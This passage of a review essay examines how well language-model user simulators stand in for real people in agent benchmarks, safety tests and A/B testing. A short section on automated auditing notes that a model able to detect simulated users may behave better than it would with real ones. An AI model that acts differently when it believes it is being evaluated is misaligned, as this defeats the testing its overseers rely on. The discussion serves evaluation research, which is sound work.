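*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on a website, a game or a document. A language model reads each session and writes a profile of the user, covering their goal, requirements, writing style and conditions for satisfaction. The simulator opens with the real user's first message, then reacts to what a new agent says and produces until the conditions for satisfaction are met or it has sent 30 messages.

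### Every new agent is a held-out perturbation

The recorded user never used the new agent, so the record contains no correct reply to it. Suppose the user saw a red logo and wrote "make it blue". If the new agent delivers a blue logo straight away, the old message makes no sense, and nobody knows what the user would have written instead.

Let m be the user's message at each turn, a the agent's reply and h the conversation so far. The probability of a whole conversation y with agent π is then

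$$P_\pi(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(m_t \mid h_{t-1})\; \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, m_t).$$

Changing the agent changes how the agent responds to a given interaction history, but not how users respond to it. A simulator that accurately predicted users' responses to every possible history could therefore be used to test any agent. However, records from an old agent cover only the histories that arose with that agent.

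A common way of building simulators makes this worse. Developers label each recorded conversation with its outcome and train the simulator to play a user with that label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two products. Customers buy product A 80% of the time when an agent recommends it, and product B 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded customers bought something. A new agent that always recommends product A would sell to 80% of real customers. But the simulator is given the label "buys" in half of its runs, as in the records, so the new agent appears to sell to only 50%.

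The same error can enter through a profile. If the old agent frustrated a user, the profile may describe that user as "easily frustrated", and the simulated user will then complain to a much better agent. One profile in Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' data listed two speech models among the user's requirements, although the old agent had introduced them. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend limiting profiles to what was settled before the conversation, such as the goal and the user's patience, and letting the user's mood develop from turn to turn. This removes the old agent's influence from the profile, but it does not prevent the user drift that Lin and colleagues found, in which the simulated user behaves like a different person with each agent.

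### Success rates with people and with simulators

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated customers on τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o (2024) as the agent. They ran every task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from no successes to five. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, each played the customer in four tasks.

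The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. The simulated average for these 18 tasks looks close, at 50%, but only because of how the researchers had picked them. Within difficulty levels, the human and simulated rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

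Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time still has a 33% probability of failing five times in a row, so new simulated runs of the hardest tasks would probably also have given a success rate above zero. Chance can't explain the gap at the 60% level, because the average over all retail tasks was about 68%, and repeated runs would therefore be more likely to raise the rate than lower it.

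The simulator also represented some people less accurately than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulator's average error was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the figure for AAVE speakers comes from only 22 people. A team that tested this agent only on simulated customers would have missed the difference between the two groups.

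Simulators can also mislead a team about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users, and judged who was responsible. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the customer more often caused the failure by misunderstanding the task or leaving something out.

Even the choice of language model to play the customer affects an agent's measured success rate. On all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did (both 2025). Two papers that use different simulators can therefore report success rates nearly nine points apart for the same agent.

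Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison. They had 451 Americans play the customer in all 165 retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 (2025) as the agent. They then repeated the tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose language models that simulated customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

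The likely reason is that simulated customers are easier to serve. They give complete information early and stay polite when the agent makes mistakes. The table compares people and GPT-4o in the role of the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
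| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100 out of four scores for behaviour, one for success rates and one for the customer's ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025), scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

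On 50 tasks, the researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini (2025) behave more like a person by instructing it to reveal information gradually, show uncertainty and push back. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was small and tested only one prompt, so a better prompt might work.

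Success is also hard to define. The people in this study considered their task successfully completed in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program had marked as failures. They considered 33% of the conversations it had marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. A simulator that matches the program's success rate may therefore still predict customer satisfaction poorly.

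Participants in both studies acted out written instructions rather than solving a problem of their own, and they interacted with only one agent. The results show that simulators can misjudge how well an agent performs, but not whether they rank agents incorrectly.

### Ranking, population and individual

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues separately measure whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether as a population they behave like real users, and whether each one keeps the goal, constraints and manner of the person it represents. A simulator can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

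Suppose two agents each do 100 jobs. Agent A does 80 of them soundly but cautiously calls only 60 of those 80 finished. Agent B does 60 soundly but calls 80 finished. Real users check the work and accept it if it is sound. The simulated user accepts any job the agent calls finished.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by real users | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Accepted by simulated users | 60% | 80% | 70% |

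The simulator approves 20 broken pieces of work from B and reverses the ranking, even though its overall acceptance rate is exactly right. Its messages can also look realistic, because a satisfied customer would write "perfect, thanks". Measuring the acceptance rate separately for sound and broken work would expose the problem.

Something similar happened in an ordinary simulation by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues. A user had asked for a video channel with a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both as image files, while another only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

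### Planting faults in simulated users

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users to find out which measures detect such failures. For each fault, they produced matched pairs of simulations, one sound and one faulty. Both simulations in a pair were based on the same real session and had the same first message, files and agent. They differed in only one part of the simulator's setup, such as its instructions or the length limit. GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) played the user in both.

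They applied four existing sets of measures to these pairs. One was the behavioural part of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index, and another came from SimulatorArena, a 2025 study of simulated users for AI assistants. The other two came from evaluation toolkits whose developers had already checked their simulators with human judges. In *VISTA* (2026), two people rated 300 simulated conversations for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the user's goal. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents, four people compared pairs of real and simulated users and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). That is good evidence that the simulated users look realistic, but it doesn't show that they judge an agent's work the way real users would.

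A measure detected a fault if the faulty simulations scored significantly lower than the sound ones at the 95% level. A set of measures detected a fault if at least one measure in it did.

| Planted fault | SimulatorArena | *VISTA* | *SWE-Together* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | missed | missed | missed |
| Stays dissatisfied because of the old agent | detected | detected | detected |
| Approves broken work | detected | missed | missed |
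| Stops too early | missed | missed | detected |
| States all requirements at the start | detected | detected | detected |
| Pursues a different goal | missed | detected | missed |
| Forgets the requirements | missed | missed | detected |
| Changes writing style | detected | missed | detected |
| Switches language | detected | detected | missed |
| Debugs the work for the agent | detected | detected | detected |
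| **Total detected** | **6** | **5** | **6** |

The behavioural index detected none of the ten, partly because it is a single measure of whole populations, while the others had several measures and could also compare individual conversations. When the faulty users changed writing style, the index scored them lower in 91% of repeated samples of 100 sessions, but detection required 97.5%.

Some measures gave higher scores to simulated users with a fault. When all the simulated users approved broken work, the best of *VISTA*'s measures scored the sound population higher than the faulty one in only 1% of comparisons. This is likely because a user who approves everything rarely contradicts their profile.

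All four sets missed favouritism, in which the simulated user excuses one agent's mistakes and praises its work more warmly than other agents'. This is the most worrying failure for anyone ranking agents, because each conversation can look normal on its own and the fault shows only when someone compares how the simulator treats different agents.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also designed their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. The measures compare the simulated ranking of agents with a ranking based on real users, then check patterns across the population, and then each conversation against the real session. But the same team chose the faults and designed the measures, and the two overlap. Three of the measures check the user's goal, requirements and manner, which are exactly what three of the faults change. The team did take many of the faults from earlier studies or from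 failures in ordinary simulations. In one such failure, a simulated user whose agent couldn't build a calling app asked for a calculator instead, which the real user had never wanted. A stronger test would use faults that another team chose.

The count of ten also depends on some narrow margins. Favouritism lowered the agreement between the simulated and real rankings by 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08). SimulatorArena's closest measure fell by 0.03, but its interval just reached zero, so it counted as a miss. A second test set a threshold that only 5% of the populations with favouritism would pass. At that threshold, the new measures kept 98% of the sound populations, while the best existing measure kept 10%.

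They are much weaker at picking out individual faulty conversations. With a threshold that let through 5% of faulty conversations, the best measure kept only 10% of the sound ones. The population measures also gave higher scores to simulated users who stopped too early. The sound simulator wrote more messages than real users do, so cutting its conversations short made them look more human.

Human raters didn't do well either. When they saw the sound and faulty versions side by side, they identified the faulty one with 56% accuracy, counting "unsure" as half right. Accuracy was only 68% even when the simulated user had switched to another language. Such a switch is hard to overlook, so the raters may not have agreed on what counted as a fault.

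### Six simulators on 351 real sessions

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then applied their measures to six simulators, using 351 sessions from 348 real users in 23 languages. The ranking test covered nine agents. For the reference ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) judged how satisfied users were from their messages in about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
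|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Team's own, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Team's own, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led at all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator had the best ranking score, although it used an older and smaller model than the team's own simulators. Its rank correlation of 0.67 means that it put about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents in the same order as real users did. The simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 got about 26 right. MIMESIS-9B, a model trained specifically to simulate users, had the second-best population score but the worst ranking score.

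The ranking score matters most to a team choosing an agent, and it was the lowest of the three scores for every simulator. Some of the reversed pairs may be agents that real users liked almost equally, in which case the mistakes would do little harm. The reference ranking relies on Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgements of the real users' messages. The same model judged the simulated users, so a consistent bias could make the two rankings look more alike than they are.

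### Simulated people in safety evaluations

Safety researchers use simulated people to test whether a model can manipulate, harm or mislead someone. How much validation these tests need depends on the conclusion researchers want to draw. A single conversation in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice shows that the chatbot can do so, as long as a real person could plausibly have written the same messages. To estimate how often chatbots give such advice, or how it affects people, researchers need simulated people who respond as real ones would.

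Tests of persuasion have some of this validation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 (2025) try to change people's minds and asked them to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. GPT-5 shifted people's beliefs significantly more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did. About half of the participants barely changed their beliefs, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then partly returned to their original view.

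An ordinary language model playing the target did not reproduce these patterns, so Moore and colleagues built a simulated target that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs. For the claim that social media make people stupid, one belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. Each argument strengthens or weakens the related beliefs, and a language model then writes a reply based on the updated beliefs. On a human-likeness scale from 0 to 100, this target scored 81, real people 80 and the ordinary language model 65. However, GPT-5.4 (2026) did the scoring, so the scores measure how human each target seemed to a language model.

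The choice of simulated target also changed which of several leading models appeared most persuasive. With one deliberately naive persuader, the ordinary target moved slightly towards the persuader's view, while the target with explicit beliefs moved slightly away. Human data support the finding that language models can persuade people, but a claim that a new model is more persuasive than the last one depends on the simulator if it comes only from simulated targets.

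Simulated targets may also be persuaded by different kinds of argument than people are. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used online discussions in which people had confirmed that a reply changed their view. Language models gave more weight to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals than these people did. In Moore and colleagues' data, and in an earlier set of 750 debates, messages that appealed more to authority were associated with less persuasion. Simulations could therefore overstate the danger of a model that cites many experts and understate the danger of one that plays on people's fears.

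In mental-health tests, a language model may play a patient who hints at self-harm, while clinicians or another model rate the chatbot's replies. If clinicians also judge the patient believable, researchers can conclude that a particular reply was dangerous. To conclude that a chatbot notices most patients at risk, they would have to compare how and when simulated and real patients reveal their thoughts. If simulated patients state the important facts as early as simulated customers do, the test will be too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations, so this comparison needs its own study.

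Automated auditing tools have one language model, the auditor, play the user, and sometimes the user's files and software too, while it searches for a conversation in which another model misbehaves. The auditor doesn't have to behave like a typical user, since it should find rare requests that lead to serious harm. But because it deliberately searches for misbehaviour, the share of audits that end in misbehaviour doesn't estimate how often real users would encounter it.

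Realism matters much more when an audit finds nothing, because a model that can tell the user is simulated may behave better than it would with a person. The clues can be trivial. When GPT-5-mini played the customer on the 50 tasks, 59% of its messages contained a long dash, compared with 1.7% of people's messages. The most relevant check against human data would be to test whether the model can distinguish real conversations from simulated ones, or behaves differently in them.

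### When simulators are worth using

The strongest practical argument for simulators is cost. Zhou, Sun and colleagues needed 495 human conversations to test one agent on 165 tasks with three people per task. Testing nine agents this way would take 4,455, and a developer might want to repeat the test after every update. Simulators make this affordable. They also let a team rerun a task with the same instructions after changing only the agent, whereas a person who has already done the task will know what to expect the second time.

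Other tests would be wrong to run on people. As Tennenholtz and colleagues point out, a live trial exposes real users to an agent that nobody has shown to be safe. Examples include testing an unproven chatbot on people in a suicidal crisis, or finding out whether a model can talk someone into violence. In these cases the realistic alternative to a simulated person is often no test, and even a crude simulator can reveal failures that a developer should fix before release. The available human data will usually come from milder situations, so researchers should treat failure rates from these simulations as rough estimates.

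For ordinary agents, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. People should test at least two agents, since testing only one can't show whether the simulator favours some agents or reverses their ranking. Good choices are agents that are close together in the simulated ranking, or that behave very differently, such as a cautious agent and one that always reports success. If the human results reverse the order, the team should rely on them for those agents and be wary of the rest of the simulated ranking.

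## What does a pass say about an intervention nobody has tried?

If researchers draw their test perturbations at random from a defined population, a pass supports an upper bound on how often the simulator fails within that population. It isn't evidence about other kinds of intervention. Predicting how people would respond to those requires assumptions about how simulated behaviour relates to human behaviour. Past data can refute these assumptions but can't confirm that they hold for a new kind of intervention.

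### Thirty passes in a row

Suppose an online shop lists every discount it might offer, from 5% to 50% on any product, and draws 30 at random. The simulator passes the equivalence test on all of them. If it would fail on a share p of the whole list, the probability of 30 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. This drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095,$$

so the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 9.5%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the simulator would have to pass 299 tests in a row. With one failure among the 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

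These are rates of failing the test. A simulator that is out of tolerance on a discount still passes up to 5% of the time, so the share of discounts on which it is out of tolerance could be slightly higher than the failure rate, up to 0.095/0.95, or 10%.

The limit also doesn't cover the size of the errors. For example, customers might start to suspect that the product is faulty when the discount is above 49%. If the discounts are spread evenly over the list, a simulator that is badly wrong on every discount above 49% could still have about a 50% chance of passing 30 random tests. A random sample therefore can't establish functional equivalence, which depends on the worst perturbation. The limit also doesn't apply if the shop offers a free gift instead, because gifts were not on the list.

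Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, developed a way to put an upper limit on the size of the error as well. For each tested scenario, such as a survey question, they record the largest discrepancy between the simulator and any human distribution compatible with the sample. A high percentile of these cautious values serves as the limit on the discrepancy for a new scenario drawn from the same population.

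The guarantee needs many scenarios. Its formula subtracts a correction from the share of new scenarios that the limit is meant to cover. At 95% confidence, the correction with 30 scenarios is more than 100 percentage points, which leaves no guarantee. With 1,000 scenarios it is still about 20 points at best, so a limit meant to hold for 90% of new scenarios is guaranteed to hold for only about 70%.

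### Surrogacy and comparability

Companies often want to predict the effect of something they have never offered before. They normally measure this with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify asked when a test on simulated users would give the right answer for real ones. They borrowed their approach from medicine, where a quick laboratory measurement sometimes stands in for a patient's later health.

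W is 1 for people who receive the new version and 0 for everyone else. X is each person's characteristics before the experiment, Y is the human outcome, and S is the simulated outcome. G indicates whether the data come from past experiments on people or from the new, simulated experiment. Persson and colleagues need two conditions.

Surrogacy, written Y ⊥ W | X, S, means that among people with the same characteristics (X) and the same simulated outcome (S), knowing who received the new version (W) wouldn't help to predict what they do (Y).

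Comparability, written Y ⊥ G | X, S, means that the link between simulated and human outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the past ones. Researchers can then learn this link from past data as a calibration function,

$$\mu(x, s) = E[\,Y \mid X = x,\, S = s\,],$$

which is the average human outcome for people with characteristics x and simulated outcome s. The human treatment effect follows in five steps.

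1. If the company ran the new experiment on people, random assignment would make the average outcome of treated people with characteristics X equal to E[Y | X, W = 1].
2. This average is the same as first averaging within each value of S and then averaging over S, which gives E[ E[Y | X, S, W = 1] | X, W = 1 ].
3. By surrogacy, W makes no difference to the inner average, which becomes E[Y | X, S].
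4. By comparability, that inner average is the function μ from past experiments.
5. The same steps work for the control group. Averaging over X and subtracting gives

$$\tau = E[\,\mu(X,S) \mid W = 1\,] - E[\,\mu(X,S) \mid W = 0\,].$$

Everything on the right comes from past human data and new simulations. The simulated users must have the same mix of characteristics as the real ones, and the company must keep the same model, prompt and settings throughout. The past data must also include the combinations of characteristics and simulated outcomes that occur in the new experiment, because μ is a guess for any combination that is missing.

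These conditions are weaker than functional equivalence, because they can hold even when a simulator is wrong, if it is wrong in a consistent way. Suppose a company's past experiments with renewal letters show that the human renewal rate is 20 percentage points plus half the simulated rate. The simulator predicts 70% for a new letter and 50% for the current one. Calibration changes these to 55% and 45%. If both conditions hold, the new letter's true effect is 10 points, although the simulator's predictions were 15 and 5 points too high and its estimate of the effect was 20 points.

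Now suppose the new letter comes in a red envelope, which raises renewals by another 5 points but doesn't affect the simulator. Surrogacy fails, and the calibrated estimate is still 10 when the true effect is 15. Or suppose a competitor has entered the market, and each simulated point now corresponds to a quarter of a human point instead of half. Comparability fails, and the true effect is 5. If the competitor had instead lowered renewals by 10 points with either letter, the estimate would still be correct, because the drop cancels in the subtraction.

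Randomness in the language model's answers causes a further error. With a linear calibration, Persson and colleagues show that the estimate shrinks by the factor

$$R_K = \frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{noise variance}/K},$$

where K is the number of simulated answers averaged for each person. If signal and noise are equally large, one answer per person recovers half of the effect and ten answers recover 91%.

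### Upworthy headlines

Persson and colleagues tried their method on A/B tests run by Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015 and recorded their clicks. They used 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. GPT-4o-mini (2024) predicted the click rate of each headline ten times, and the researchers averaged its predictions. Among real visitors, questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points.

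| Method | Estimated effect (percentage points) | Share of the human effect | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

The last two methods combine many decision trees and can fit curved relationships. Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods close the gap because the remaining difference is within sampling error, but that doesn't establish equivalence. For the random forest, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −0.01 to 0.09 points, so the method could still be missing three quarters of the human effect. The data are about as consistent with it recovering the full effect as with it recovering little more than a third.

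The intervention wasn't new either, because the researchers predicted each test with a calibration fitted to the other tests, which included people's reactions to other question headlines. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the work, calls Upworthy a near-ideal case because the treatments are short texts and language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what makes headlines engaging. The effect of a new layout or pricing model would be much harder to predict.

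### A test that can only reject

Persson and colleagues also propose a way to check surrogacy on past experiments. Researchers fit the calibration function to some of the human data, use it to predict the outcomes in the rest, and average the errors separately for the treated and control groups. If surrogacy holds and the function fits well, each average should be close to zero.

For Upworthy, they fitted the function to the earliest 80% of the question tests and predicted the click rates in the last 20%, pooling both kinds of headline. Linear calibration missed by 0.20 percentage points, or 3.8 standard errors, and was rejected. The random forest and the boosted trees missed by 1.6 and 1.4 standard errors and were not rejected. These are errors in the overall click rate. On the treatment effect itself, linear calibration missed by 2.3 standard errors.

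A rejection shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Surrogacy may fail, the link may have changed between the early and late tests, or the calibration may have the wrong shape. Here the likely cause is the straight-line calibration, since the more flexible methods used the same predictions and passed.

A calibration that passes may still be wrong. The flexible methods missed the average click rate by 0.07 to 0.08 points, about two thirds of the treatment effect, and passed because the standard errors were nearly as large. Pooling groups can also hide errors. If a calibration were 0.1 points too high for questions and 0.1 too low for other headlines, the pooled error would be zero, but the estimated effect would be off by 0.2. Testing each group separately would reveal this. But if all past letters were sent in white envelopes, no analysis of them can show what effect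 a red envelope would have.

A worst-case limit on the error doesn't help much. Persson and colleagues derive one from the total variation distance between the old and new data, and for the early and late Upworthy tests it came to 3.30. Click rates lie between 0 and 1, so no effect could be that large, and the actual error was at most 0.00013.

### Simulating 67 marketing tests at Amazon

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) compared simulations with 67 past marketing experiments at Amazon, in which customers had seen different texts, images or layouts. For each experiment, they used a general-purpose language model to simulate 1,000 customers. Each simulated customer had the profile of a real participant, saw both versions in random order, and decided whether to click.

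The simulated effect had the same sign as the human one in 70% of the experiments (standard error 6 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect simulator would have scored below 100%, because many of the real effects were too small to measure reliably. Hut and Masoero also sorted each result into "launch", "harmful" or "inconclusive". The simulated verdict matched the human one 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Agreement was this low largely because the simulated effects were far too big, which made the simulator too confident.

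They corrected the size of the estimated effects with data from before each experiment. They simulated the same customers with only the existing version, compared the answers with what those customers had done, and fitted a curve that turned simulated click probabilities into realistic ones. In the 16 experiments where they tried this, the squared error of the estimated effects fell by a factor of about 77.

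That reduction is less impressive than it sounds because the real effects were small, so a forecast of no effect might have achieved much of it. The correction also comes from data without any treatment, so it can improve the simulator's estimate of how often customers click, but not of how they react to a new banner. Hut and Masoero conclude that the uncalibrated simulator isn't ready for launch decisions, and they see its most immediate use in flagging likely losers before a real test.

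### Is agreement on past studies enough?

Many researchers first show that a language model reproduces some human results and then use it where they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues argue that such a check can't justify replacing people with the model in confirmatory research, which aims to establish whether an effect exists. They cite the claim by Centaur's developers that their model can predict behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in natural language, a far wider range than anyone could test.

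Their argument rests on two requirements from earlier work in econometrics. The model must not have trained on the studies used to validate it, or it will score too well on them. Replacing human answers with simulated ones must also not change the averages that researchers use to calculate the effect. Accurate predictions don't guarantee this, because small errors can differ between the treatment and control groups. To check the second requirement for a new study, researchers would need the human answers that the simulation was meant to replace.

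Human experiments require extrapolation too, but less than simulators do. A shop that tests a discount on customers in March and introduces it in April assumes that customers haven't changed, but it has seen how real people respond to that discount. If it had tested the discount only in a simulator, it would also have to assume that real customers respond as the simulator predicts.

### Combining people and simulations

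Hullman and colleagues prefer to use simulations alongside a human sample. Suppose the company sends its new letter to 100 randomly chosen customers, and 46% renew. The simulator predicts 58% for these 100 people and 62% for 10,000 other customers from the same population. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n - \lambda\,(\bar S_n - \bar S_N) = 0.46 - \lambda\,(0.58 - 0.62),$$

where Ȳ is the human average, S̄ the simulated one, n the 100 customers in the sample and N the 10,000 others. With λ = 1 the estimate is 50%, and with λ = 0.5 it is 48%.

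The simulator's predictions are 12 points too high for the people in the sample, but this does no harm because the same error appears in both simulated averages and cancels. Only the difference between the averages is used, and it suggests that the sample happened to contain customers who were less likely than usual to renew. To estimate a treatment effect, the company repeats the calculation for the old letter and subtracts the result.

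How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between people's outcomes and the predictions for them. With many simulated customers and the best choice of λ, n people give as precise an average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

people would without the simulator. At a correlation of 0.7, 100 people are worth 196. At 0.2, which is what Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, they are worth 104.

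Published gains are close to the lower figure. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample to at most 11,275, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. If a human decision cost $1 and a simulated one 1 cent, the simulated decisions would have cost $1,000 and saved at most $1,275. In two social surveys with 100 human answers each, the gain was up to 14%.

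Poor predictions can make the estimate worse if λ is fixed at 1. If predictions vary as much as people's outcomes but are uncorrelated with them, the variance doubles, and 100 people give only the precision of 50. With the same spread, simulations help only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. Choosing λ from the data avoids this problem, because poor predictions then push λ towards zero and the estimate returns to the plain human average. The company gains nothing from the simulations it paid for, but its estimate is still valid.

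This method requires people to receive the new letter, so it makes trying an intervention slightly cheaper but doesn't predict the effect of an untried one. Persson and colleagues also recommend a pilot study with people. The ideal size of the pilot increases with the loss from a wrong decision and with how much the new treatment differs from past ones.

### The Lucas critique

Economists have argued about untried policies for much longer. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that people base their decisions on what they expect, and that a new policy changes what they expect. For example, prices and wages rise faster in a boom than in a slump, and some people had inferred that permanent inflation would bring a permanent boom. But once workers and firms expect inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the old relation no longer holds.

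The same can happen to a simulator. Suppose a shop offers a discount twice a year, and sales rise by 30% in those weeks because customers stock up. A simulator fitted to these sales records will predict the same rise if the shop offers the discount every week. But customers who know that next week's price will be just as low have no reason to stock up. In Persson and colleagues' terms, comparability fails because the same simulated outcome now corresponds to a different human outcome.

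Lucas's argument is also the best case for simulators built on theory. If a model represents what people want and how they form expectations, researchers can change the policy in the model and work out the new behaviour. In the Mexican school-subsidy study, a model of this kind predicted the response to a payment absent from its data. Manning and Horton's agents, built on a theory of strategic reasoning, did better in new games than agents told to pick particular numbers.

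Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, measured the potential advantage in simulated economies. Neural networks trained on an economy's ordinary history predicted its next state well, but their errors after extreme shocks were up to about 40 times as large. Xu then trained the same networks on data an economic model had generated for rare shocks and other policies. This roughly halved the errors after extreme shocks. Under new policies that pushed the economy into unfamiliar states, errors fell by a factor of 10 to 280.

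However, the economic model that generated the extra training data had also generated the test data, so the theory was correct by construction. No theory of human behaviour is that accurate, and a wrong one would have given the networks wrong examples. The experiment shows how much a correct theory helps, but a team still has to test whether its own theory is correct.

Broad training data may partly serve the same purpose, since a language model's training text describes many shops with many discount policies. GPT-4 also predicted the relative sizes of human effects well in survey experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended. But most of those experiments tested short messages, and people who answer one survey have little time to adapt their expectations to a new policy.

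### Choosing what to test next

Ranking ideas for later human tests requires much less than equivalence, because those tests still determine which ideas work. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, half of them good, and a simulator that gets the sign right 70% of the time, as at Amazon. It recommends 50 ideas, 35 of them good. Testing only these raises the success rate from 50% to 70% but misses 15 good ideas. If only ten of the 100 ideas are good, the simulator recommends 34, seven of them good. The success rate roughly doubles, from 10% to 21%, but most of the recommended ideas still fail.

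Hullman and colleagues consider this use less risky than substitution, but warn that many effects in social science are small, so a small bias is enough to reverse their sign. In one set of simulated bargaining and auction experiments, 10 of 12 effects had the expected sign, and the two that did not were smaller effects.

Some teams may want to skip human tests when the simulated result is clear enough. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives a rule for this. The paper covers automated quality scores for AI products, but its reasoning also applies to simulated effects. The team needs a record of past interventions with both simulated and human effects measured, because a simulator can satisfy surrogacy within every experiment and still be useless for predicting the effect of a new intervention. If a one-point simulated effect corresponded to a human effect of half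 a point for one letter and minus half a point for another, the team couldn't tell from a third letter's simulated effect whether it helps or harms.

In Schultzberg's main example, the scores explain 60% of the variation in true effects between interventions, a strong relationship. With a 10% limit on the risk of a wrong decision, the team could launch 14% of its ideas and drop 6% without a human test, but it would still have to test the other 80%.

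The rule was stricter with real data. Schultzberg had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly readers could tell from each of 183 Upworthy headlines what they would get, and compared the changes in rating with the changes in clicks. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation, and under the rule all 183 headlines needed a human test. This shows that the rule can be used to detect a score that isn't good enough. It isn't evidence that language models can't predict clicks, because the model was rating clarity.

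Once a team starts skipping tests, it stops collecting the data that would show whether skipping them is still safe. Hut and Masoero point out that such a filter could remove ideas that benefit customers whom the simulator represents badly, and nobody would see the lost benefit. Schultzberg proposes running the human test anyway on a random share of the ideas that would have skipped it. The share has to be random because a team that checks only the cases it doubts won't learn how often the simulator is wrong when it seems certain.

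## Does a pass show that the simulator works as people do?

A pass shows only that the simulator's behaviour was close to people's on the perturbations tested. It doesn't show that their behaviour would be close on every other perturbation in the test domain, or that the simulator produces its behaviour by the same inner process as people.

Suppose a simulator of the slot-machine game matches real players when the payoffs swap at trials 35, 50 and 65. The human data directly support a claim about those three swaps. To extend it to any swap between trials 30 and 70, researchers need a random sample of swaps or a reason to think that behaviour changes gradually from one to the next. Many processes can produce the same choices, so a claim about the inner process needs other evidence, such as response times or the effect of distracting the players.

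### Testing a turnstile

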